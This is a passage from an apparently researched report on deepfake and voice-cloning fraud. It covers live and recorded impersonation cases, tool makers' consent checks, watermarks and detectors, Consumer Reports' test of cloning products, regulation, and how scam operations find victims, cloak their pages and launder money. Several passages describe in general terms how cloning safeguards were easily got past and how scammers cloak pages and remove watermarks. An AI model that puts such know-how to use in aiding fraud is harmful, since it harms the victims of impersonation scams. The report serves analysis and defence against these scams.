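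In March 2025, a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore fell for a similar scheme, which the police describe in *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). On 24 March, a scammer posing as the chief financial officer contacted him on WhatsApp. A supposed lawyer then called to stress secrecy, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom call with a fake chief executive and others, and on 26 March he transferred more than $499,000. He realised it was a scam on 27 March, when the scammer asked for another $1.4 million. By the next day, the police in Singapore and Hong Kong had secured all the money he had sent.

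The police did not specify whether the Zoom video was live. Two weeks earlier, they had issued a general warning, *Joint Advisory On Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025), about scammers who allegedly used AI to pose as company executives. Finextra's *Singapore authorities warn of rise in deepfake corporate video calls* quotes the warning as referring to "live-streamed" Zoom calls and to a belief that scammers had altered their own appearance. This describes live face swapping, but the police did not present its use as confirmed, and they issued the warning before the director's call.

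A later Singapore case makes a recording seem more likely. In May 2026, scammers invited victims to a Zoom conference about the Strait of Hormuz that appeared to include Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, the country's president and several foreign officials. Malay Mail (2026) reported that one victim lost at least S$4.9 million. This time the police obtained footage, which they analysed in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The speech did not match the speakers' lips, and all of it came through one account instead of each participant's own. The police concluded that the scammers had laid fake speech over pre-recorded videos.

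Wong's double acknowledged the victim's attendance in the closing remarks. A scammer who knows the victim's name in advance can prepare a line like that to make a recording feel like a live meeting.

In both Singapore schemes, the fake lawyer did much of the persuading. The victims had no reason to know what this person looked or sounded like, so the scammer playing the part could improvise without imitating anyone. The recorded executives only had to make the lawyer's story believable.

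### The Veriff call and the Rebholz interview

The attempt against Veriff, a company that verifies people's identities online, is more likely to have been live, but the evidence comes from the company itself. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1502* (2026), Andrea Rozenberg, who leads its emerging markets, received an urgent WhatsApp message and then a video call from what looked like Veriff's chief executive, Kaarel Kotkas. She noticed that the caller lacked Kotkas's Estonian accent, checked with Kotkas on Slack, the company's messaging service, and sent no money.

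The entry's only source is a LinkedIn post that Kotkas wrote in April 2026, about a year after the call. He and Veriff described the fake as a real-time deepfake. Rozenberg was the only person on the call, and the entry mentions no recording or outside examination. Veriff also benefits when people worry about false identities. The account may still be true. A recording is harder to pass off as live in a private call than in a large meeting, but the caller could have opened with a short clip.

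The missing accent fits live voice conversion, which would have kept the operator's pronunciation. It also fits an operator who used no voice software, or a cloned voice that had lost the accent. How much the scammers prepared is unknown, but they at least had to find a picture of Kotkas, choose an employee who would take his call and get her phone number.

Of these cases, Jason Rebholz's is the most clearly live, because it happened in a job interview, where the interviewer can ask anything and a recording would soon have failed. Rebholz runs Evoke Security, an AI security company, and in January 2026 he advertised for a security researcher on LinkedIn. A stranger messaged him within hours, and he ended up interviewing a deepfaked candidate, according to CybersecAsia's *Deepfake job applicant nearly fools AI-security CEO in hiring interview* (2026). IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango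 with a deepfake applicant* (2026) also reported the interview.

Rebholz told The Guardian that the candidate's face looked soft around the edges and that parts of the body disappeared and reappeared, which are typical faults of a mask. He finished the interview and sent the recording to a contact at a deepfake detection company, who judged the image to be AI-generated. This is stronger evidence than Veriff's because a second person could examine the video, although that person's company, like Veriff, sells protection against deepfakes. The speed of the first message suggests that the people behind the candidate had a false identity ready and were waiting for a suitable job.

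An interview is in one way the easiest live deception. Rebholz had never met the candidate, so the face had to look human but didn't have to resemble a particular person, and the operator could speak in their own voice. However, the operator had to talk about security research for a whole interview, which most people could not do.

Other security companies have reported similar interviews. *How a failed job interview reveals a troubling new trend* (Morse, 2025) describes how Dawid Moczadło, the co-founder of a data security company, realised during an interview that the candidate was using AI to hide his appearance. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, told Computer Weekly that a deepfake candidate had applied to it twice. Biometric Update's *Scale of deepfake hiring fraud necessitates real-time detection* reports that Reality Defender, another detection company, staged a fake interview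 on Zoom with "widely available tools". These companies are better than most at noticing a fake and have more to gain from publicising one. An ordinary employer might never notice, so the reported cases could exaggerate the problem or be only a small part of the total.

### How far the barrier has fallen for live calls

Mylius's phrase fits live calls much less well than recordings. It is close to true of the software, because a person with a gaming computer and one photograph can change their face for free, and someone with no technical skill can pay about $2,500 to have everything set up. But the result still depends on the operator's own face, as Cross found in his hotel room. To imitate somebody the victim knows, the operator also needs a matching voice, the right language and accent, and enough knowledge to answer questions about work or family.

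Live calls are also slow. An operator who made twenty calls a day would need 50 years to match the 365,000 views of the fake David Taylor-Robinson video on TikTok. Live impersonation therefore makes most sense when one victim can pay a lot, or when a scammer needs to show a face to keep a long romance scam going.

The gangs' choices support the same conclusion. The Arup scammers may not have had a good enough live tool in January 2024. But that hardly explains why the scammers who imitated Singapore's prime minister in May 2026 used recordings, which an unexpected question cannot expose. Cox published his test of Haotian that same month, and the scammers, who took millions from one victim, could easily have afforded the program.

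Software may eventually replace the human speaker as well. ElevenLabs already advertises a delay of about a tenth of a second for its fastest voice, and a chatbot could generate the words. Scammers would then no longer need a fluent operator, but the software would still need the information that the impersonated colleague would have.

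## What tool makers do to stop impersonation

Recorded fakes are so cheap to make that price alone keeps few people out. The company behind a hosted service can still choose to refuse a customer or require proof that the person being copied has agreed. These safeguards have a drawback for the company, because honest customers have to get past them too. ElevenLabs says on its *Safety* page that it aims for maximum friction for bad actors and a "seamless experience" for legitimate users, which is difficult when the company can't tell the two groups apart.

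### Checks before cloning

The weakest check is a tick-box where the customer declares that they have the right to clone a voice. A fraudster will tick it anyway, but it may stop someone who hadn't thought about consent, and it gives the company grounds to close an account later.

A spoken consent phrase is a much stronger safeguard. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes one for developers who build the company's voices into their own software. The developer enters the speaker's name and receives a phrase that works only once and soon expires. The speaker reads it aloud, and Speechify checks that a transcript of the recording matches the phrase and that the voice matches the sample to be cloned.

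A common way to compare two voices is the cosine similarity that researchers also use to rate clones. If r is the list of numbers describing the voice in the consent recording and s is the list for the sample, the software accepts the match when:

(r · s) ÷ (‖r‖ ‖s‖) ≥ τ

The company chooses the threshold τ. A higher threshold rejects more honest speakers who have a cold or a bad microphone, and a lower one accepts more people who sound similar. Because the phrase is new each time, old interviews with a politician are very unlikely to contain it. This makes the check well suited to stopping the scams in Atherton's roundup, which mostly copied people with plenty of footage online.

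Some companies also compare each voice sample with a stored list of well-known people's voices and block any match. This protects only the people on the list, which might include a president but probably not a regional premier or a Thai newsreader. It can't include every private person whose voice could be cloned, such as someone's daughter.

Identity and payment checks make a customer easier to find, though they don't establish that the person being imitated consented. Companies usually settle for a payment card, because asking every customer for a passport would put many off and leave the company holding sensitive documents.

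None of these consent checks stops a scammer who uses a ready-made voice to play a bank official or an invented lover. Senator Maggie Hassan noted in letters published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) that ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", including one called the "velvet rogue".

A company can instead screen the script and refuse phrases common in scams. This could catch a demand for gift cards from a supposed tax office. It would be far less useful against a fake kidnapping, because the apology Deborah Del Mastro heard could also be a line in a family drama.

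### Identifying a fake afterwards

A watermark is a faint signal that software adds to generated speech. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, trained two neural networks together, a generator that adds the signal and a detector that finds it. If x is the speech and δ(x) is the signal that the generator produces for it, the marked speech is:

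x′ = x + δ(x)

Training penalizes the networks when the signal becomes audible, and when the detector misses marked speech or flags unmarked speech. The generator learns to use auditory masking, in which a louder sound hides a quieter one. The detector gives a result for each of the thousands of values in a second of sound, so it can find a short generated passage inside a genuine recording.

A watermark helps only someone who has a recording and the right detector. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* page, the company's detector recognises only ElevenLabs' watermark, which no other platform can currently read. An investigator with a clip of unknown origin would have to try one company's detector after another, and a negative result would not show that the voice was real.

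An output classifier detects statistical traces that a company's software leaves in audio, so it also works on audio that has no watermark. ElevenLabs reports 99% precision and 80% recall for its classifier on unmodified files. Recall of 80% means it misses one in five clips made with ElevenLabs. Precision, the share of flagged clips that came from the company, depends on which clips people submit.

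If ElevenLabs tested 1,000 of its own clips and 1,000 others, its classifier would flag 800 of its own and about 8 of the others. If police then checked 10,000 recordings, of which 100 came from ElevenLabs, the classifier would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag about 80 of the other 9,900, so about half of the flagged recordings would be false alarms. Results could be worse for scam calls because phone lines alter the sound.

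Tracing connects a clip with the account that made it. The tool maker needs either a record of what each account generated or a watermark that differs from file to file. ElevenLabs now uses such watermarks. Tracing identifies an account rather than a person, so its usefulness depends on how well the tool maker checked the customer's identity.

### Consumer Reports' test of six products

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Justin Brookman, its technology policy director, told a Senate subcommittee that it had chosen companies with free or cheap tools and a range of safeguards (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). Researchers tried to clone an employee's voice with each product, using publicly available audio, and easily succeeded with four.

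The table combines Brookman's account with the prices that NBC Miami reported at the time.

| Product | Proof of consent | Price of a clone | Easily cloned the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick-box or similar declaration | $5 | Yes |
| Speechify | Tick-box or similar declaration | Free | Yes |
| PlayHT | Tick-box or similar declaration | Free | Yes |
| Lovo | Tick-box or similar declaration | Free | Yes |
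| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | $1 | No |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | Free | No |

The four free services asked only for a name, an email address or both. NBC Miami reported that Consumer Reports also got past Resemble AI's check without much trouble and found Descript's somewhat effective. Some coverage counted five companies with weak safeguards rather than four because it included Resemble AI.

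The companies defended themselves in general terms. One told NBC that it had "implemented robust safeguards". ElevenLabs cited its blocked voices, its voice verification and its support for C2PA, a standard for recording a file's origin in the file, according to Biometric Update. These measures did not stop the researchers from cloning a colleague's voice. Biometric Update also thought a $5 charge was not much of a barrier.

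In early 2025, a newcomer could choose among several well-known voice-cloning products that relied on the customer's word that they had the right to clone a voice. But Consumer Reports picked the six products to show different practices, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of all voice-cloning services lack a serious check.

*Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), an earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, found much the same when researchers tried to make politicians appear to say false things about elections. Speechify and PlayHT each produced a convincing clone in all 40 of their test runs. Only ElevenLabs recognised and blocked American and British politicians, though it let through major politicians from the EU. ElevenLabs did best in this test but was in the weakest group in Consumer Reports' test, because a list of blocked voices can protect Joe Biden but not a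 Consumer Reports employee.

Both tests predate the changes that companies made in 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one since. Speechify's stricter process is the clearest improvement. Until 23 September 2026, it accepted a name and an email address from developers as proof of consent. The company usually gives 12 months' notice of such changes but gave less this time because it considered unchecked cloning "a safety liability". Voices that customers had already cloned still work, including any cloned without permission.

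### ElevenLabs from 2023 to 2026

Soon after ElevenLabs opened its tool to the public, people used it to fake abusive speech in celebrities' voices. The company responded in January 2023 with a statement, preserved as AI Incident Database's *Tweet* (2023). It said it could already trace any audio to the user who had made it, and it suggested three further safeguards: requiring payment details or full identification before cloning, requiring customers to read out a set text, or withdrawing the tool and checking every cloning request by hand.

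ElevenLabs released its classifier in June 2023. After the fake Biden call in January 2024, the company banned the account responsible, Fortune (2024) reported. Cloning a voice already required a credit card, but neither that requirement nor the tracing prevented the harm. It was unclear whether the company had given the customer's details to the authorities. In February 2024, it introduced "no-go voices", initially for candidates for president or prime minister in the US and UK, according to GZERO Media.

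By August 2025, ElevenLabs was also using voiceCAPTCHA to ensure that customers of its high-fidelity cloning tool could clone only their own voice. Its current safety page lists a similar check for Professional Voice Cloning, along with vetting at sign-up, blocked celebrity voices, and monitoring by software and human reviewers. The page doesn't list voice verification for instant cloning, which works from a short sample. If instant cloning still relies on the customer's word, a scammer could use it to avoid the strictest check and would have little need for the high-fidelity tool, since two short recordings were enough for the convincing clones in Barrington's study.

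ElevenLabs started adding watermarks to its audio in June 2026 with Google DeepMind's SynthID system. Daniel Fletcher wrote in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the marks survive trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type, though this is the company's own finding. The first phase covered text-to-speech by free users and, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, a few paid features. That phase probably covered few cloned voices, because cloning had required payment. The company planned to cover all subscriptions and products during July. Clips from before June 2026 have no watermark, so this method can't identify the audio in any case in Atherton's February roundup.

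The rules have become stricter too. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October, counts an unsuccessful attempt to break them as a violation. It also covers copies of the software that customers run on their own equipment by agreement. The safety page says that the company refers illegal activity to law enforcement, but the policy says only that the company "may" do so, where the law requires it or to deal with a serious risk of harm.

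The company acted on two of the three ideas from January 2023 by requiring payment for cloning and applying voice verification to its professional tool. There is no sign that it ever acted on the third, which was to check every request by hand.

### Consent on video services

Evidence about video services is thinner. HeyGen's consent rule did not prevent the fakes of Olga Loiek in 2024. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested another service, VEED, that year. Like Invideo AI, VEED required users to upload a specific spoken statement before cloning a voice, while ElevenLabs and Speechify did not. The researchers still judged the safety measures insufficient or absent in all the tools they tested, and Hassan questioned VEED and other companies two years later.

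A spoken consent statement shows at most that the owner of the voice agreed. Someone who makes an avatar of themselves can give consent on camera, but lip-sync starts from existing footage, and the person in it doesn't have to be present. The service could require that person to appear on camera and compare their face with the one in the footage. That would block many scams, but it would also prevent a studio from dubbing an old film.

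### Hassan's questions

On 16 April 2026, Senator Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED. Her office announced the letters in the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). Several of her ten questions to ElevenLabs were about figures that companies rarely publish, including how many users it had banned for scams, how often its block on public figures worked, and how many attempts at cloning without consent it had caught before and after the clone existed.

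Those last two numbers would give the share of detected attempts that the company stopped in time. If it had caught 900 attempts before cloning and 100 afterwards, the share would be 90%. But the calculation leaves out every clone that nobody noticed, so a company that rarely looked for misuse could report a high share. Outside tests like Consumer Reports' would still be necessary.

The companies' replies do not appear to be public. In an interview for Marketplace's *Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?* (2026), Hassan said the private sector had a "spotty record" on scams. She discussed banks and social media platforms but not the voice companies. Speechify tightened its consent process five months after her letter. The letter and the earlier criticism from Consumer Reports may each have contributed, but the company mentioned neither in its notice to developers.

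### Why open-weight models make the checks optional

All these safeguards depend on the company running the model, so they don't apply to someone running a private copy of an open-weight model. A developer can include a watermark or a consent check in the code it publishes, but users can remove it.

In *Voice Cloning with Consent*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, proposes a "voice consent gate" that allows cloning only after the speaker has explicitly agreed. The gate could help an honest developer who wants to build an app on an open model, but it can't force someone who downloads the same model for fraud to get consent.

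Hugging Face also notes that voice cloning can let people who have lost their speech talk in their own voice again, and can help others learn a language or dialect. Releasing models openly has further advantages. Patients can keep recordings of their voice on their own computer, and they won't lose their synthetic voice if a company closes. Researchers can study how the models work and use them to train detectors, and developers can adapt them to languages that commercial services neglect.

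Supporters of release often add that withholding a new model would achieve little when similar ones are already available. The argument is good when the new model is no better than its predecessors, since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded, but it is weaker when the model is clearly more convincing or easier to run.

The harm from openly releasing models also depends on how many scammers the hosted services turn away. The tests of 2024 and 2025 suggest that these services turned away few people who tried to clone a voice, so open models made little difference to who could get a clone. If other companies follow Speechify, scammers will have more reason to use open models.

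### What the law requires of tool makers

The broadest legal duty in force is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. In *Complete Guide to EU AI Act Watermarking Requirements for Generative AI* (Ahmed, 2026), Zohaib Ahmed, the chief executive of Resemble AI, writes that the article took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers them too.

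Companies changed their products as the deadlines approached. Resemble AI made its watermark the default, as head of product Obaid Ahmed announced in *The Watermark Can't Be Optional Anymore. So We Made It the Default* (Ahmed, 2026). When Fletcher introduced ElevenLabs' watermark, he mentioned that a growing number of places require marking.

Marking is useful only if people can check for it. A study for the European Commission (2026) reviewed methods for marking and detecting AI-generated audio, and their limitations, to help with the codes of practice under Article 50. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says it gives regulators, police, journalists and fact-checkers access to its watermark detector because of its commitments under the EU code, but that list doesn't include people who receive suspicious voice messages.

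The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover Article 50, so developers of open-weight models have to provide marking too. But the law can't ensure that a criminal with a private copy of a model leaves the marking switched on. Because Article 50 is about disclosure, a company can comply while letting a customer clone a stranger's voice, provided that it marks the result.

Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis" have required services that edit faces or voices to verify their users' identities and to prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited. Underground sellers such as Haotian AI have little reason to comply.

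The United States relies on state laws and general consumer protection. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Congress that Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people against strangers who clone their voices for profit. The act can also make a tool's supplier liable, but only if the tool's main purpose is to reproduce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission, so it probably doesn't cover a general cloning service. California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect on the same day as Article 50, requires large providers to mark generated audio, images and video and to offer a free detection tool.

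Congress has considered the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised replicas. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted to advance it on 18 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). It does not appear to have become law since.

Consumer Reports believes regulators could act under existing law. When it announced its 2025 assessment, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, it argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection rules. Its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) also urged the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to finish a rule against impersonating individuals, which would hold companies responsible for knowingly facilitating fraud.

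The closest precedent has since weakened. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce unlimited detailed fake reviews, arguing that supplying such a tool was itself unlawful. The commission set aside the resulting order in December 2025, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. In testimony to the Senate's committee on ageing, Winters (2026) described an executive branch "unwilling to hold technology companies accountable". In the Biden case, the $6 million fine and the criminal charges were against Steven Kramer, the consultant who commissioned the call, not the company whose software made the voice.

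## What a scam needs besides the fake

If anyone can make a convincing fake, a newcomer to fraud might no longer need the specialists who run large scams. Investment scams are a good test of this idea because getting from the advertisement to the payout involves several different jobs. Many of the advertisements in Atherton's February roundup were for investment scams.

The most detailed evidence about those jobs comes from 1.9 terabytes of files that an anonymous source leaked to Swedish Television. The files came from two groups of call centres, one in Georgia and a larger one based in Israel and Europe. The broadcaster shared them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and about 30 media organisations published their findings in March 2025 under the name "Scam Empire". According to Cavaglieri's *Scam Empire*, an article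 for the British consumer group Which?, the call centres took at least $275 million from 32,934 people in 33 countries, or about $8,350 each. They had been taking money since early 2021, before most of today's voice and video tools came out.

### Finding victims

The call centres depended on outside marketers, known as affiliates, to find victims. The affiliates' advertisements imitated famous news outlets and used celebrities to promote the investments. Qurium (2025), a Swedish digital-security organisation that analysed the leak, wrote that without them the call centres "would not have any victims to call". In such a business, the affiliates are most likely to make the deepfakes, and the people on the phones may never see them.

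Affiliates need somewhere to advertise, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sells much of that space. Reuters journalists reviewed internal Meta documents for stories collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The total includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so it is not an estimate of fraud alone. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the projection "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but did not provide one.

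A narrower estimate in the documents is more useful here. Meta calculated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Together these figures give a rough price for reach:

$7 billion ÷ (15 billion × 365) = $0.0013 per showing, or about $1.28 per thousand

At that rate, it would cost about $467 to show an advertisement 365,000 times, the number of views the fake David Taylor-Robinson video drew on TikTok. The rate is a worldwide average, and reaching people in rich countries probably costs more.

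Buying advertising space also takes little skill. In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed advertisements that promised a return of 10% a week. He used intermediaries, told them he wanted to run banned advertisements, and paid $30 or less to set up each account. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people and brought dozens of inquiries. Horwitz then told the people who inquired that it was a journalistic test, so the test does not show whether a beginner could turn inquiries into deposits.

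The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1268*, which Atherton cited in his February fraud passage, covers Meta's revenue from scam advertising. It lists the AI systems that rank and approve Meta's advertisements, but no voice or video generators. The MIT tracker's language model still classified the incident as fraud, so the monthly ranking that Mylius gave The Guardian can include cases where AI helped to sell a scam advertisement rather than make one.

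### Hiding the page and collecting contacts

Many scammers use cloaking software to hide the web page that an advertisement leads to. The software shows a harmless page to the people who check advertisements and the real one to intended victims. *Inside Keitaro Abuse* (2026), by the security company Infoblox and the advertising-security firm Confiant, examined misuse of one commercial program, Keitaro, over four months from October 2025. It found about 15,500 domains that criminals were using with the program.

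That report is the source for the AI Incident Database's Incident 1486, whose title describes an "AI-Themed Investment Scam Network" that used cloaking across 15,500 domains. The title is wrong because the domains belonged to many separate criminals and also spread malware and other kinds of scam. Investment scams were the largest category, but Infoblox did not say how many domains used deepfakes. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial interest in emphasising the threat.

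One group in the report, which Confiant calls FaiKast, runs advertisements with deepfake newsreaders. People who click on them see a copy of a news site, such as Canada's CBC, with invented reader comments and a link to a fake trading platform. One platform is called Quantum AI, the name used in the Andrew Forrest advertisement. A second group, WickedWally, also uses deepfake news reports. Scammers commonly use cloaking to hide their pages, but WickedWally doesn't need it because its pages look enough like ordinary marketing.

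Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, started from a Quantum AI campaign and traced several other deepfake campaigns, which used different languages and public figures, to the same group. By June 2024 the team had found hundreds of domains promoting the campaigns, each accessed an average of 114,000 times. Someone who saw these advertisements in several countries might mistake the work of one established group for that of many newcomers.

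The page usually ends with a form for the victim's name and phone number. In the investment scams Infoblox describes, someone posing as an "account manager" then calls the victim repeatedly to get a first payment.

### Persuading people to pay, and to keep paying

Qurium's *The Milking* describes how the scam operations whose files leaked divided this work. They had a call centre and a back office, and a "conversion" department enrolled people who had responded to an advertisement. The leaked files from Georgia include more than 20,000 hours of recorded calls.

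One victim, a British tradesman whom reporters call Mark, spent hours on the phone with a woman using the name Liliana Molina over a few weeks in 2024. He was sceptical at first, but a website that appeared to show his investments growing persuaded him, and he lost at least £25,000. "On the platform it all looks real", he told the reporters. Their account of his case doesn't mention a deepfake.

Fake trading sites like Mark's were central to the business. OCCRP's *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* found that clients of most of the brands withdrew only about 2% of their money. For five brands that had once held South African licences, the figure was about 10%. Scammers need a large supply of these sites because the authorities close them. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced the seizure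 of 503 fake investment websites in a single set of actions.

The phone calls were cheap. Leaked financial records in Qurium's *VoIP Providers serving the Scam Empire* show that one network of call centres paid at least €1 million for internet phone services from late 2020, or about €37 for each of its 26,800 victims. The callers' wages would have cost far more.

### Moving the money

The call centres paid heavily to collect victims' money. They relied on outside firms, which they called payment service providers, to supply bank accounts in the names of other companies and pass the money on. Stocks, Roonemaa and colleagues (2025) report in *Huge Ecosystem of Unregulated Payment Providers Helps Scammers Collect Victims’ Money* that these firms charged between 10% and 17%. When Mark agreed to send £7,000, one of them supplied an account within minutes. At those rates, its fee would have been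 between £700 and £1,190, while a cloned voice costs a few cents a minute and a short fake video costs a few dollars.

One provider, Britain Local, charged 13% and earned at least $650,000 in about eight months, which implies that it handled around $5 million. Another, which the scammers called LWires, used at least 13 companies and 18 bank accounts to move more than €4.9 million from 600 people in under two years. A beginner with a laptop and a face-swapping program could not easily build an operation like that, but might be able to hire one.

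Helena Wood of the fraud-prevention service Cifas told the reporters that the providers were "basically a money laundering service". Kathryn Westmore of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said such services were common in drug smuggling but less so in fraud. Experts know little about how the providers operate, so nobody can say with confidence how readily they would accept a new customer.

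### The Taiwanese ring

The clearest example of specialists working alongside AI is a Taiwanese romance scam, Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database. On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over it. They allege the ring took at least NT$900 million (about $28 million). They are seeking at least 25 years in prison for its leader, surnamed Huang, and 18 years for his wife.

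Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026) describes how the ring allegedly divided the work. From 2022, a lead-generation team created dating profiles with photographs of women. When someone responded, a new-customer team took over, posing as the women and asking the victim to buy fish oil or a power bank for NT$1,000 to NT$2,000 to help them meet a sales target. A cultivation team then built up the romance and asked for gifts such as phones. Women from a public relations team met victims in person, sometimes had sex with them, and collected cash and presents. A returning-customer team later asked for money for medical bills and living expenses.

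The ring also used the first purchase to test the victim. According to Taipei Times' *Taipei indicts 57 over romance scam*, the new-customer team posted buyers' details and chat records in a group chat, where members decided which team would take each buyer next. The ring's software engineer, surnamed Chung, also built a system for tracking staff performance. Prosecutors say members who missed their targets suffered physical and sexual punishments.

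Focus Taiwan reports that the ring defrauded more than 20,000 people, while Taipei Times reports that it targeted that many. Dividing the money by 20,000 gives NT$45,000 per person, but this average is unreliable because the true amount and number of people could both be higher, and some of the 20,000 may have lost only the price of a power bank or nothing at all.

Chung's other product was the voice software. Focus Taiwan describes a voice changer that let ring members sound like women from the public relations team on the phone. Taipei Times describes a program that learned the women's voices and took over some conversations, possibly without a human operator. Bhatia, in *A Taipei Fraud Ring Trained an AI*, cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that it was trained on the voices of 22 female employees. If so, the software did more than disguise the speaker, and "voice-cloning" in the Focus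 Taiwan headline is a fair description.

According to the indictment, the women whose voices the ring copied worked for it and met victims. That is hard to reconcile with the argument of Bhatia, whose company sells deepfake detection, that the women on the calls never existed and that investigators therefore have no real voice to compare with a recording. The meetings with victims may even explain why the ring wanted custom software, since a man who had been on a date with a woman would expect to hear the same voice when she called him.

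The software let men make calls that would otherwise have needed a woman, and perhaps one particular woman. It could not replace a woman on an in-person date, and the ring still employed people to find victims, assess them and keep them paying. AI made this organised group more productive without replacing its specialists.

### Smaller groups

Other Taiwanese cases involve far fewer people. Taipei Times (2026) reported that prosecutors in Taichung indicted four alleged members of a ring that used deepfakes to take NT$200 million from at least 55 Chinese nationals. That is more than a fifth of what the 57 are accused of taking. But a gang in China helped the four obtain the personal information they used. Taipei Times (2025) described nine people arrested over deepfake video calls and fake energy investments. Their seven known victims lost NT$3.5 million (about $117,000), or roughly $13,000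 for each person arrested.

Hong Kong police had charged 14 people over a deepfake cryptocurrency fraud by October 2026, according to The Standard's *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam*. The 14 include an alleged mastermind and the person in charge of the scam centres, and four also face charges of handling suspected criminal proceeds. The number of people charged is a poor guide to how many a scam needs, since police may miss some members and outside suppliers rarely appear in the same indictment.

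Some phone scams need hardly any of these stages. The men who rang Deborah Del Mastro needed a phone number, a crying voice and a way to receive $5,400 in Mexico. The caller in Indore collected money through QR codes. Neither needed an advertisement, a website or a call centre, so "effectively no barrier to entry" describes this kind of fraud much better than it describes an investment scam. But fake kidnappers were at work before voice cloning, which suggests the barrier was already low.

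### A hypothetical budget

The invented budget below shows how much a scammer saves when the fake becomes free. It compares a small team that takes $100,000 from about 12 victims with one person who takes $10,000 from one or two victims. Both originally pay $2,000 for a fake video, a deliberately high figure.

| Hypothetical cost | Team | One person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video and voice | $2,000 | $2,000 | Assumption |
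| Advertising | $12,800 | $1,280 | 10 million or 1 million showings at $1.28 per thousand |
| Cloaking and fake trading site | $2,000 | $2,000 | Assumption |
| Staff | $16,000 | $0 | Four people for two months at $2,000 a month, or unpaid work |
| Phone calls | $500 | $50 | Rounded from Qurium |
| Moving the money | $13,000 | $1,300 | 13%, Britain Local's fee |
| **Total** | **$46,300** | **$6,630** | |
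| **Total with a free fake** | **$44,300** | **$4,630** | |

The team saves 4% and the single person saves 30%. If F is the old price of the fake and R is the cost of everything else, the share saved is:

F ÷ (F + R)

R grows with the size of the scam, but F barely changes, because the same video can be shown to any number of people. Cheap fakes therefore help small operators most, which gives some support to Mylius's view. The savings also depend on what the fake cost before. If it had cost $264, the earlier estimate for twenty versions made with the slowest open-weight model, the team would save only 0.6% and the single person about 5%.

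Cheap software may save the team more on advertising than on the fake, but the budget doesn't include this benefit. Suppose the software lets the team try many versions of an advertisement, and the best one draws twice as many victims per showing. The team could then reach its 12 victims with half the advertising and save $6,400, more than three times what it saves on the fake. A better fake might also mean fewer hours on the phone. No one seems to have measured either effect.

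The single person's column is also optimistic because it assumes that someone working alone can persuade strangers to hand over thousands of dollars, and that a payment provider will accept a customer with so little business.

### Renting or automating the other stages

A defender of Mylius's view could reply that a newcomer can hire others to do each of these jobs. The leak largely supports this. The call centres themselves hired affiliates, phone companies and payment providers, and new providers regularly contacted them on Telegram to offer their services.

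The 007TG platform sold such services. Di Girolamo (2026), in *Deceptive by Design*, an investigation by the American nonprofit C4ADS with the Associated Press, describes 13 products that scammers in the Philippines used. They helped users run many social media accounts, send automatic replies, translate messages and track potential victims, but none was for making deepfakes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) links the platform through payment records to four scam networks that received at least $75 million. According to the entry, nobody knows how much of that money 007TG helped to bring in.

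Scammers who rent services risk losing them. Payment providers often stopped working and told the call centres to send no more money. In December 2025, 007TG closed down after announcing that hackers had damaged its systems. A gang with several suppliers can cope with losing one more easily than a beginner who has only one.

AI has also made some of the work easier. Di Girolamo describes KT, a translation service for scammers that covers more than 100 languages and includes a role-play chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users could give the chatbot knowledge of a particular industry, which might let a poorly educated worker pose as an expert. Tools like KT lower the language and education barriers to this kind of fraud, which a fake video does not do.

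But the gangs that use such tools still employ many people. CloudSeven, a 007TG product, monitored employees' computer screens, which would be useless to someone working alone. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press story, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while supervisors walked around with electric batons. His records show about 50,000 targets in one month.

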